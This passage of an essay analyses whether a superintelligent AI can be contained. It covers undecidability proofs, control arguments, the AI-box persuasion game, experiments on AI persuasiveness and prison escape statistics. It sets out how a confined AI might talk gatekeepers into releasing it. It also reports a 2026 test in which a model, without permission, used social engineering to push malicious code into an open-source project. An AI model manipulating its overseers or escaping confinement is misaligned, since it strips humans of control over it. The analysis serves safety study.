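This proves that no checker can judge every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that R can simulate any program, that D can contain any program, and that R has at least one operation that harms people. Anyone trying to contain even one fixed R could then face any halting question, depending on D. The researchers conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", because no single algorithm can solve every instance.

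The proof is correct but has little to do with intelligence, because HaltHarm is two lines long and T needn't be intelligent. If you replace "harm people" with "print the letter Q", the same argument shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will print a Q. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same limit applies to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, meaning any question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

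### What keepers can still do

Alfonseca and colleagues use "containable" in an unusual sense. They call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. A box doesn't have to filter actions this way. A prison wall holds prisoners without anyone predicting what they would do outside, and confinement as Lampson defined it doesn't require prediction either. The proof even relies on isolation, since T has to run without affecting anyone.

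The 2021 article begins with a "best-case scenario" in which the keepers already have a perfect box and are deciding whether to open it. Its theorem is about whether they can certify that a machine is safe to release. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues wrote an earlier version in 2016, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, with the same proof but a broader conclusion, that containment is impossible in principle. In 2021 they narrowed this to "total containment" and added a passage on approximate solutions.

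A month after the article appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It distinguishes between a procedure that works on every program and a proof about a particular program. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras's theorem, can still be proved. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have formally verified much more complicated software, including an operating system.

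Alfonseca and colleagues could answer that a machine able to run any program as a subroutine is different from the program that prints one sentence. CSER replies that people could design the machine not to run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems we want it to solve aren't arbitrary either. That reply was more plausible in 2021 than it is now, because AI agents routinely write and run new programs, and much of their value comes from doing so.

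Keepers can limit how long those programs run, though. If HaltHarm cuts T off after a million steps and does harm only if T has finished by then, a checker can run T for a million steps in isolation and see whether it finishes. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also want every AI to stop after a finite number of steps. They agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, which for them means that its outputs satisfy a function that captures human values. But they argue that people could build AIs entirely from operations already proved to be aligned, so that safety would come from the design instead of a later test. Their approach would probably require a different kind of AI, because today's leading models are enormous arrays of numbers produced by training, and nobody can prove much about how these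 models will behave.

A checker can also reject any program it can't prove safe. Similarly, airport staff who confiscate every large bottle of liquid don't need to work out which ones contain explosives. If the keepers have defined harm correctly, such a checker never lets a harmful program through. The theorem implies only that it will reject some harmless ones.

Iyad Rahwan, one of the six researchers, has pointed out that a containment algorithm might never finish. According to the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, he said that its users would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped the harmful AI, which would make it "unusable". A deadline solves this problem, because the checker can refuse anything it hasn't reached a verdict on within, say, an hour. According to the article, approximate methods can make the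 error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. A cautious checker can make all its errors by refusing. This again reduces usefulness, possibly by a lot, since a checker that could prove nothing about a superintelligence would have to refuse everything it did.

### Finite memory

Unlike Turing's machines, real computers have limited memory. A closed computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n possible states. If it runs for more than 2^n steps, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself forever. A checker could therefore decide whether any program on that computer halts by waiting long enough.

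The time required is very long, however, because even one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so about 10^2,466 possible states. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) compares the task to solving chess, which has a finite number of positions, about 10^44 by his figure, but far too many to search. He concludes that safety on one fixed, finite machine is decidable, but that the hardest cases are intractable. If a verifier has to cover every possible finite machine, the problem becomes undecidable again, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

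A keeper usually has to worry about only one machine, and a particular case can be much easier than the general problem. In chess, for example, nobody can search the whole game, but any competent player can prove that a king and queen beat a lone king. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his result concerns the worst specifications, not all of them. Keepers can choose a machine and a safety rule that make it easy to prove the machine follows the rule, although a machine that is easy to analyse may be less capable.

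### The case for taking the theorem seriously

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that keepers could choose such a machine. They say formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling. They think a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input.

They support this with the busy beaver, a puzzle about very small programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. The busy beaver for n states is the n-state machine that, starting from a blank tape, writes the most symbols before it stops. When the article appeared, mathematicians knew the exact answer only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state machine anyone had found wrote 4,098 symbols and took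 47,176,870 steps, and nobody could analyse about 40 others. The best six-state machine they mention wrote more than 10^18,267 symbols. They argue that if such small programs are so hard to analyse, deciding whether a superintelligence will harm people must be harder.

In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the 1989 champion is the true busy beaver. This was possible even though the general problem is undecidable, as CSER's reply would lead one to expect. But it took 35 years to confirm the answer for machines with only five states, which gives some support to Alfonseca and colleagues.

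They also admit that the same reasoning covers ordinary software. Nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, but people open apps every day and it hasn't happened. Incomputability alone therefore can't be what makes a superintelligence dangerous, because it applies to a calendar app too. They answer that "practical safety" may not carry over to a machine that learns and adapts. That seems right, since a calendar app isn't searching for ways around its restrictions. But this argument depends on what a superintelligence might want and be able to do, not on the halting problem.

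The theorem also leaves out most of what makes harm hard to predict. To know whether the cancer cure is safe, the keepers have to know what a molecule does in the human liver, and they couldn't learn that from the machine's code even if the halting problem were decidable. The theorem doesn't cover human mistakes either, such as accidentally connecting a test environment to the internet.

### What a program does and how it does it

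Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that we might not know when a superintelligence had arrived, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is intelligent. Fox doubts that the theorem applies, because it concerns only which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and Fox suspects that intelligence also depends on how the program produces those outputs. A program that takes a billion years over each answer may compute the same function as a fast one, but few people would call it equally intelligent.

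Fox calls a machine contained if neither its output nor the way it computes that output leaks classified information, meaning anything that could hurt humanity if it got out. A program might handle a secret while working and then give an innocent answer, but anyone able to inspect its memory would have the secret. Another program could give the same answers without ever touching the secret, so the answers alone don't determine whether a machine is contained. Rice's theorem rules out general tests only for properties that depend solely on a program's input and output. It therefore doesn't apply to containment, and Fox concludes that whether a general test for containment exists is still an open question.

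This is little reassurance for anyone trying to confine a program. Fox's standard is stricter than the one in the 2021 article because it covers the computation as well as the output. The HaltHarm argument relies directly on the halting problem, not on Rice's theorem, and a version that ends by revealing a secret would probably also defeat a checker for Fox's kind of containment. Fox himself expects containment to be undecidable, partly because a machine might persuade someone to reprogram it, but that is evidence about people and doesn't show whether an algorithm can decide containment.

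### Programs that rewrite themselves

Even if the keepers prove a program safe, it may become unsafe when it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns the program with index x into the program with index Φ(x). He proves that if Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether the change preserves the program's safety status. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, with "keeps its safety status under Φ" as the non-trivial property.

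He also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it does, and so is no longer general, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a rule repeatedly rewrites a program, each time making it print 2 wherever it used to print 1, 1 wherever it used to print 2, and 4 wherever it used to print 3. Suppose also that a program is safe if it always gives an answer and never prints 4. No algorithm can decide for every program whether this rule will keep it safe, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever print 3. But the rule will turn a program that always prints 1 into one that always prints 2, then back again, and so on forever. That program never stops changing what it does, yet it's easy to prove that it will never print 4. As with Alfonseca and colleagues' result, a theorem about all programs doesn't determine which particular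 ones we can prove things about.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a checker that looks at a program's behaviour on only a finite number of inputs can approve the program at every stage even though it misbehaves on some other input. This is a serious problem for testing, because a machine that has passed a million test questions may behave differently on the next one. It is less of a problem for proof, because a person can sometimes tell from the code what a program will do on every input, for example when it ignores its input and prints 1. Today's AI developers rely mostly on tests, so the result should worry them more than its general wording suggests.

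A related danger is that a system may run uncertified while its operators check its latest version. Pausing it during the check removes this danger but makes the system less useful.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second AI to check the first leads to an endless chain of supervisors, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI and so needs its own supervisor. But a simple program can verify a proof that only a far more capable mind could have written, so the keepers could require the machine to attach a proof of safety to each action. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses this method, and notes that it keeps the checker fast but prevents the machine from taking any safe action whose proof is too complex. He describes boxing as another sacrifice, in which the machine gives up its ability to act on its surroundings.

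### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that humans can't fully control a superintelligence by any method, including confinement. He says that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they put resources into it, and that nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved even in principle. He regards confinement and shutdown switches as temporary measures at best.

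Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout. People who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders, while handing over control lets the system decide for them. He concludes that neither option gives us both control and safety.

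The dilemma is real, but it depends on a demanding standard of safety. People give bus drivers control over their lives for twenty minutes at a time, but can still complain, get off or have the driver sacked. The two middle options in the car example are similar compromises. Both are imperfect, but either would be much better for a passenger than a car that stops dead on the highway.

The philosopher Sawsan Haider also argues that complete control is unattainable, defining it as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Hardly any control meets that definition, but partial control can still prevent a particular harm. For example, a dog's owner can't fully predict what it will do, but can keep it out of the road with a lead.

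Yampolskiy also quotes people who disagree with him. Tobias Baumann, a researcher on AI risk, put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at about 90%, or 80% after taking other people's views into account. Yudkowsky, who has called the task impossible, explained that he meant only that he couldn't see how to do it. He also said that with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances. On that view, the obstacle is a lack of time and second chances rather than a mathematical barrier.

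In his strongest argument, Yampolskiy claims that we can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and that where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". A constant risk of catastrophe on each use would build up towards certainty over many uses, but the risk could fall over time. If it began at 0.1% and the keepers halved it after each use, the total risk over an unlimited number of uses would be at most 0.2% (0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% and so on). Nobody knows whether keepers could improve that quickly, especially if the machine were improving too.

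## Experiments in persuading a gatekeeper

People have tried to find out by experiment what a guard would do after talking with a program for two hours, since no theorem about programs can predict this. The first experiments were a game between volunteers, and later ones were controlled studies with thousands of participants. The game is closer to what a gatekeeper would face, but the studies are much more rigorous.

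### The AI-box game

In 2002, Yudkowsky devised a game in which one person plays a confined AI and another plays its gatekeeper. They talk by text for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The AI player may lie and may promise anything within the story, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats. If the gatekeeper never lets the AI out, the AI player pays a small sum the two agreed on beforehand.

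Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules only after his second game. The gatekeeper may use bad logic, drop out of character or just keep refusing, but has to go on talking and can't consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper wants to test the AI's cure for cancer, the AI player decides the result. A real gatekeeper could take time to think, ask a colleague and test the drug independently.

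Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would never have fallen for it.

He won both games in 2002, against Nathan Russell with $10 at stake and David McFadzean with $20. He later reported three more, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing.

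The other well-documented player writes under the name Tuxedage. In 2013 he lost his first game as the AI and then beat SoundLogic, an experienced gatekeeper, who forfeited $40. He also won a game as the gatekeeper by persuading the AI player to give up and stay in the box. After that he lost twice as the AI, with $750 at stake in each game, and later announced another win.

Tuxedage gives his final record as three wins and three losses. The games he describes match this record only if he counts his win as gatekeeper, which leaves two wins in five games as the AI. But in another update he mentions two late wins instead of one, which would make it three wins in six games as the AI. Either way, he won about half the time or a little less as the AI.

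In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch, a software engineer, describes playing against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch was so sure of winning that the game at first seemed a waste of time. They played from separate rooms with no money at stake. After about four hours of conversation, Datawitch, exhausted, typed the words that released the AI, and concluded that "my mind is less defensible than I thought".

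In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, another player describes losing as the AI to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. One reader commented that, to win, a gatekeeper need only concede that each argument might be right and still refuse to release the AI, which mostly means being bored for two hours.

### What a few games can show

Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are consistent with a chance of winning anywhere from about 15% to 95%, assuming it was the same in every game. At 15%, he would win three or more of five games about 3% of the time, and at 95%, he would win three or fewer about 2% of the time. Adding Tuxedage's five games, on the lower count, gives five wins in ten. This narrows the range only to about 19% to 81%, and it assumes that the two men were equally persuasive.

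The published games are also a poor sample of all the games people have played. A gatekeeper who let the AI out has more reason to write about the game than one who said no for two hours. Suppose the AI won five games out of 100. If players reported all five wins but only five of the 95 losses, readers would see the AI winning half the time. One reader of Datawitch's account, who had won as the gatekeeper and never reported it, raised this worry.

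The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only people who wanted to confine a superhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine one persuading them. That might select for stubborn people, or for unprepared ones. He didn't follow this policy in his three later games, when the money tempted him and his challengers seemed merely curious to him. Tuxedage accepted the highest bidders. An employer would choose guards differently, and a guard who thinks the conversation is silly might be harder to persuade than someone who enjoys arguing about superintelligence.

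The amount of money at stake seems to have mattered. The AI player won all four games known to have had $40 or less at stake, but only one of the five with hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake. If the stakes made no difference, a split this lopsided would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, though it is easy to find a pattern in a few games by sorting them after seeing the results. The one gatekeeper who lost at high stakes has written that he began the game intending to ignore the money. He doubts that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

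A real guard would have more to lose than $750, which suggests that the games make escape look too easy. But a large bet may make players more stubborn than real guards would be. An AI can argue about a real guard's reasons for keeping it locked up, and it might convince the guard that opening the door is right because it would save lives. In a game, no argument about the imaginary world can cancel the bet, so a player who believes that a real guard should open the door will still refuse in order to keep the $750.

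Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't tell why the gatekeepers gave in. Some might have done it to make other people worry about AI. A reader of Datawitch's account suggested letting a trusted third party read the logs and answer a few questions, such as whether anybody had offered a real bribe. Tuxedage did something similar by letting an earlier opponent read the log of the SoundLogic game, who confirmed that both players had followed the rules. That is good evidence that the game took place, but it doesn't show whether the same argument would work on someone guarding a real machine.

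The players' forecasts are more informative than their win rates. Before playing Tuxedage, SoundLogic put the chance of losing at 1%, then raised it to 10% after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games. The next two gatekeepers put theirs at 2% and less than 1%. Tuxedage put his chances of winning the three games at 95%, 90% and 85%. His expected number of wins was therefore 2.7 by his own forecasts and at most 0.13 by the gatekeepers', and he won one game. Alexei, who beat him in the second of these games, said afterwards that he had judged his resistance by whether he could think of an argument that would persuade him, and that this was a terrible method.

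Datawitch argues that the wins are weak evidence about a superintelligence because the human AI players were handicapped. They had ordinary minds and a few hours, and could get out only if the gatekeeper agreed. A real machine might work on the same guard every day for a year. The wins are a fair reply to anyone who thinks a determined person can always refuse, because some determined gatekeepers agreed to release the AI player. They don't show how often this would happen. The rate matters because even a 1% chance of talking a guard into switching off the other safeguards would limit how much protection those safeguards could provide. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

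### AI models against human experts

Controlled experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers assign people at random and report failures as well as successes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data.

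In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Points gained over the control group | AI's further lead, in points |
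|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were a strong test of the AI. They included four world champions, chose the policies that everyone argued about, and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand. The best could win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. Across the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual whose estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

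The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the coached debaters tied with it. The limit also cut the number of factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims was a good predictor of how much people changed their views, and a better one than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell which partners were making false claims.

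Keepers could therefore take an easy precaution by delaying the machine's messages to the guard and limiting their length. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and everyone who has won the AI-box game while playing the AI typed at human speed.

A much tighter limit on how much the AI can say might be more effective. Yudkowsky once proposed a harder version of his game, in which the AI gets to say only one sentence before the gatekeeper can destroy it. He thought he had a decent chance of winning but hadn't played it. Someone replied that intelligence must stop helping below some message length, because no single character could convince anyone of much.

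The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is much more certain.

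Most of this persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A voter persuaded months before an election has time for the effect to fade, but a guard may open the door before it does. Keepers could require a waiting period before any release, though none of these experiments measured how much of the effect remains after one night.

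### When the target has something to lose

Participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on quiz takers who earned more for correct answers, so being misled cost them money. Each question had two possible answers, and a persuader, either a human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer the quiz taker towards the right one on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

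When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. Some would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, since guessing between two answers is wrong half the time. The gap of about ten points between Claude and the humans is therefore a better measure of Claude's persuasiveness, and it is large for a model that is now two years old.

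The quiz takers often didn't know the answer, so it made sense for them to listen to someone who might, whereas a guard with a rule against opening the door already knows what to do. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude became less persuasive over repeated questions while human persuaders did not, probably because people noticed that Claude had misled them. A machine that lies to the same guard every day may also become less persuasive, although a machine could tell the truth for months before lying.

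In a single conversation, an AI that lies can be nearly as persuasive as one that tells the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the theories, but this safeguard depends on the model following the instruction. Later corrections reversed the effect, so requiring gatekeepers to discuss each session with a colleague may reduce the risk.

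Keeping the machine from learning about the guard might also help. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 on a bot that changed its choice only when given information relevant to its goals. When o3 could see what the bot knew and wanted, it did very well. When it had to find out by asking, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

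Then the researchers replaced the bot with people, and o3 beat the human persuaders. Its lead was statistically significant only when it could see what its targets knew and cared about. Hiding this information about a guard might therefore take away some of the advantage, but newer models may be better than o3 at finding it out by asking questions. People also evidently respond to things that a strictly rational bot ignores. Keepers who want the bot's resistance to persuasion could leave the final decision to a simple program that checks fixed conditions and doesn't read arguments.

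### Persuasion over eight weeks

A confined AI could act as a helpful assistant and nudge its user a little towards releasing it whenever the subject comes up, without ever openly asking. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of gradual persuasion on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, while others used an ordinary chatbot. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

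Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views differ). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments which put people in openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such conversations.

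A gatekeeper whose job is to question the machine and judge whether it is safe may not have that protection, because they have to hear its case, like the person in the open conversation. An engineer who only asks it to fix code is more like the other users. Keepers could therefore lower the risk by not letting anyone who can release the machine talk to it. The covert result might also underestimate how persuasive a machine could be if it chose its own moment, since economic policy may seldom come up in ordinary use, whereas a guard has to think about the machine's confinement every day.

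*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of such power outside experiments, although every campaign and intelligence agency could buy it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) likewise suggests that real-world influence may be harder than persuasion in a study. This is surely partly because voters ignore most political messages. An AI's keepers are in a different position, because they built it to use its answers.

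### From changing a mind to opening a door

If an AI shifts a group's opinion by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale, everyone may have moved a little, or one person in seven may have moved from one end of the scale to the other. Keepers would worry much more about the second case. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human groups. Some of those who switched may have been only slightly opposed at first.

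Most guards are presumably far from willing to open the door. Suppose guards' willingness follows a bell curve, and each guard opens the door once that willingness passes some threshold. Suppose also that a conversation raises everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation, which is more than the open conversation achieved in the eight-week study. If half the guards were already prepared to open the door, the conversation would raise that share to 69%. If only one in 1,000 were, it would raise the share to about five in 1,000. In the second case, an effect that looks impressive in a survey would change few guards' decisions, although it would make a release about five times as likely.

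Nobody knows whether willingness to break a rule changes in the same way as an opinion. A guard can agree with everything the machine writes and still keep the door shut, because the rule applies no matter who wins the argument. People do this constantly at work. A bank clerk may believe a customer's sad story and still refuse to hand over money without identification. Measuring whether people donate a little of a bonus they received ten minutes earlier is a poor substitute for studying that decision. But most people who break rules at work don't see it as a momentous choice, and a machine could start by asking for something small. Corrupt relationships between prisoners and staff are a better guide to that process than any of these experiments.

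Training probably helps. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that even modest instruction offers some protection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. A well-informed guard should therefore be harder to persuade, though persuasion would still be possible.

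Requiring two guards to agree would probably help more, though the second adds little if the same argument works on both. Yudkowsky suggested committee versions of his game but left them to others because they would take too long to play.

At least one model has already tried to manipulate a gatekeeper. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Without permission, it used social engineering, meaning manipulation aimed at getting past security, to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer decides what goes into the project, much as a guard decides who leaves. The incident is evidence that a model may attempt this when it has a task to finish, but we can't estimate a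 success rate from one attempt.

### What a decisive study would measure

A more decisive study would hire people as guards for several weeks and train them. A written rule would forbid them to grant a certain permission, and they would lose pay if they broke it. They would consent in advance to unannounced tests but wouldn't know which conversations were tests, much as airport screeners don't know which bags contain an inspector's fake weapon. The main result would be the number of guards who broke the rule. The researchers should also count smaller lapses, such as carrying a message or failing to report a request from the machine.

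In a controlled experiment, some guards would deal with an AI that wasn't trying to get out, to show how many break the rule without being persuaded. Others would face a skilled human, or an AI with a word limit and a delay. It would be worth varying how much the AI knew about each guard and whether a second person had to approve a release. Independent readers should see the transcripts even if the public doesn't.

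The study would have to be large. If none of 300 guards gave in, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate of giving in was below about 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, they would need more than 750 guards in each group. That is far more people than have played the AI-box game in public. The persuasion experiments were well above that size, but they needed people for only a few minutes at a time.

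Ethics would limit what the AI could do. Tuxedage spent nearly as long making sure SoundLogic was all right after their game as he had spent playing it, and he disliked the methods he had prepared. A university would probably forbid some of them, so the study might underestimate what a machine that used them could achieve. The guards might also guess that the door led nowhere and take the rule less seriously, which would make the AI seem more persuasive than it was. Repeating the study with each new generation of models would at least show whether guards gave in more often as the models improved.

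## How human prisoners and captive animals get out

Some governments publish the number of prisoners who escape, so we can work out a base rate for human captives.

### How often prisoners escape

In England and Wales, the prison service HMPPS (2026) recorded 14 escapes in the year to March 2026. Prisons held 87,342 people at the end of that year, according to the *Offender Management Statistics Bulletin, England and Wales* (2026), so the rate was 1.6 per 10,000 prisoners. All 14 got away from staff who were escorting them, for example to a court or a hospital, and none broke out of a prison. Private contractors lost only one prisoner for every 54,000 journeys. No more than four prisoners have broken out of closed prisons in any year for two decades. Among Category A prisoners, whose escape would be the most dangerous to the public, there have been two escapes in 29 years.

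HMPPS counts people who walk out of open prisons separately, as absconders, because no physical barrier stops them. There were 78 in the latest year. Among people held in open prisons for theft, the rate was 112 per 1,000. Staff choose prisoners for open prisons partly because they seem unlikely to run, so walls probably make even more difference than these rates suggest.

The United States has no national count of escapes, and agencies define escape differently. Bryce Peterson, who studies escapes at the CNA Center for Justice Research and Innovation, estimated more than 1,000 a year among nearly 2 million people in custody (GPB, 2023), or at least 5 per 10,000. CBS News' *Prison escapes in America* found over 1,100 escapes in 26 states over five years, but about a third were in Montana, where all but three of the 381 escapes were from unsecure facilities. Florida's prisons can hold about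 100,000 people, and officials there reported 93 escapes in one year. Of those, 88 were from outside work squads or community centres that weren't secure (WFSU, 2015). The other five amount to about 0.5 per 10,000 prisoners.

Older American figures are much higher. Culp (2005), in *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States*, estimated that about 1.4% of prisoners escaped each year between 1988 and 1998, with 88.5% of escapes from minimum-security facilities. Escapes seem to have become rarer since then. The South Carolina Department of Corrections counted between 3 and 11 a year from 2014 to 2020 and none in the next five years, and the Michigan House of Representatives' *Corrections Data Prisoner Escapes* lists none from 2018 to 2022. But part of the difference probably comes from how escapes are counted. Slate's *How often do prisoners escape* (2001) gives 14,307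 escapes for 1994, in a series that seems to include prisoners who were only absent without leave.

Most escapers don't stay out for long. In England and Wales, 10 of the latest 14 were back in custody within 30 days, as were 48 of the 78 absconders. *Catch 'em if you can* (Peterson, 2024) studied 610 people who escaped from American prisons and jails and found that the authorities recaptured more than 91% of them. Peterson told NPR that people on the run need food and shelter, and that each time they steal something or meet someone, they are more likely to be caught. Those who stay free longest tend to be low-risk prisoners whom nobody is trying very hard to find.

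Few escaped prisoners hurt anyone. Peterson puts the share who use violence in the community at under 10%, and probably under 5%. According to a survey described in Prison Legal News' *Prison Population Up, Escapes Down*, escaping prisoners killed five private citizens in 1989 and 1990, during more than 15,000 escapes, or about one death per 3,000 escapes. But a single escape can be far deadlier than the average. In 2022, a convicted killer named Gonzalo Lopez escaped from a prison bus in Texas and killed a family of five, as many private citizens as the survey counted over two years.

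### Prisoners let out by mistake

Many more prisoners in England and Wales get out because somebody miscalculates a sentence or misplaces a warrant. HMPPS recorded 192 such "releases in error" in the year to March 2026. Despite the name, this report classes them as lapses, because nobody persuaded or tricked the staff. Prisons released 14,643 people from their sentences in the last quarter of 2025, and at that pace about one release in 300 was a mistake.

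The table gives every rate per 10,000 people in the whole prison population, including those in low-security facilities.

| Prisoners | Period | Rate per 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| US prisons, all escapes | 1988–98 | About 140 |
| US prisons and jails, all escapes | 2023 estimate | At least 5 |
| Florida, all escapes | One year, reported in 2015 | 9 |
| Florida, without work squads and non-secure centres | The same year | 0.5 |
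| England and Wales, absconds from open prisons | Year to March 2026 | 8.9 |
| England and Wales, escapes from escorts | Year to March 2026 | 1.6 |
| England and Wales, escapes from closed prisons | Year to March 2026 | 0 |
| England and Wales, releases in error | Year to March 2026 | 22 |

Lapses therefore outnumber breaches by a wide margin. Closed prisons have become so good at preventing breakouts that most remaining failures are clerical mistakes.

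Prisons often learn late that they have released someone in error. HMPPS first reported 262 releases in error for the year to March 2025. It later moved four of them to other categories and added 54 that staff had recorded after the deadline, for a total of 312. Q Radio's *179 prisoners freed in error in England and Wales in single year* reports that the count for April to October 2025 also rose, from 91 to 129. An official review by Dame Lynne Owens found that understanding of the true extent of the risk is still limited. If a prison can take months to notice that it has freed the wrong man, it may report no errors when some have occurred.

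When a prisoner causes a mistaken release, for instance by posing as another prisoner, HMPPS counts it as an escape instead. A deception that nobody detected would remain in the figures as a clerical error, so we can't be sure how many of the 192 releases involved a prisoner fooling the staff, though there is no sign that many did.

### The escape from Clinton

Staff very rarely help prisoners escape. The criminologist Jeff Mellow called it "super rare" in a 2022 interview with TIME, quoted in Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *An Alabama correctional officer helped a murder suspect escape* (2022). According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Escape Offenses*, none of the 280 people sentenced for federal escape offences in 2022 was an officer or prison employee who had helped a prisoner escape.

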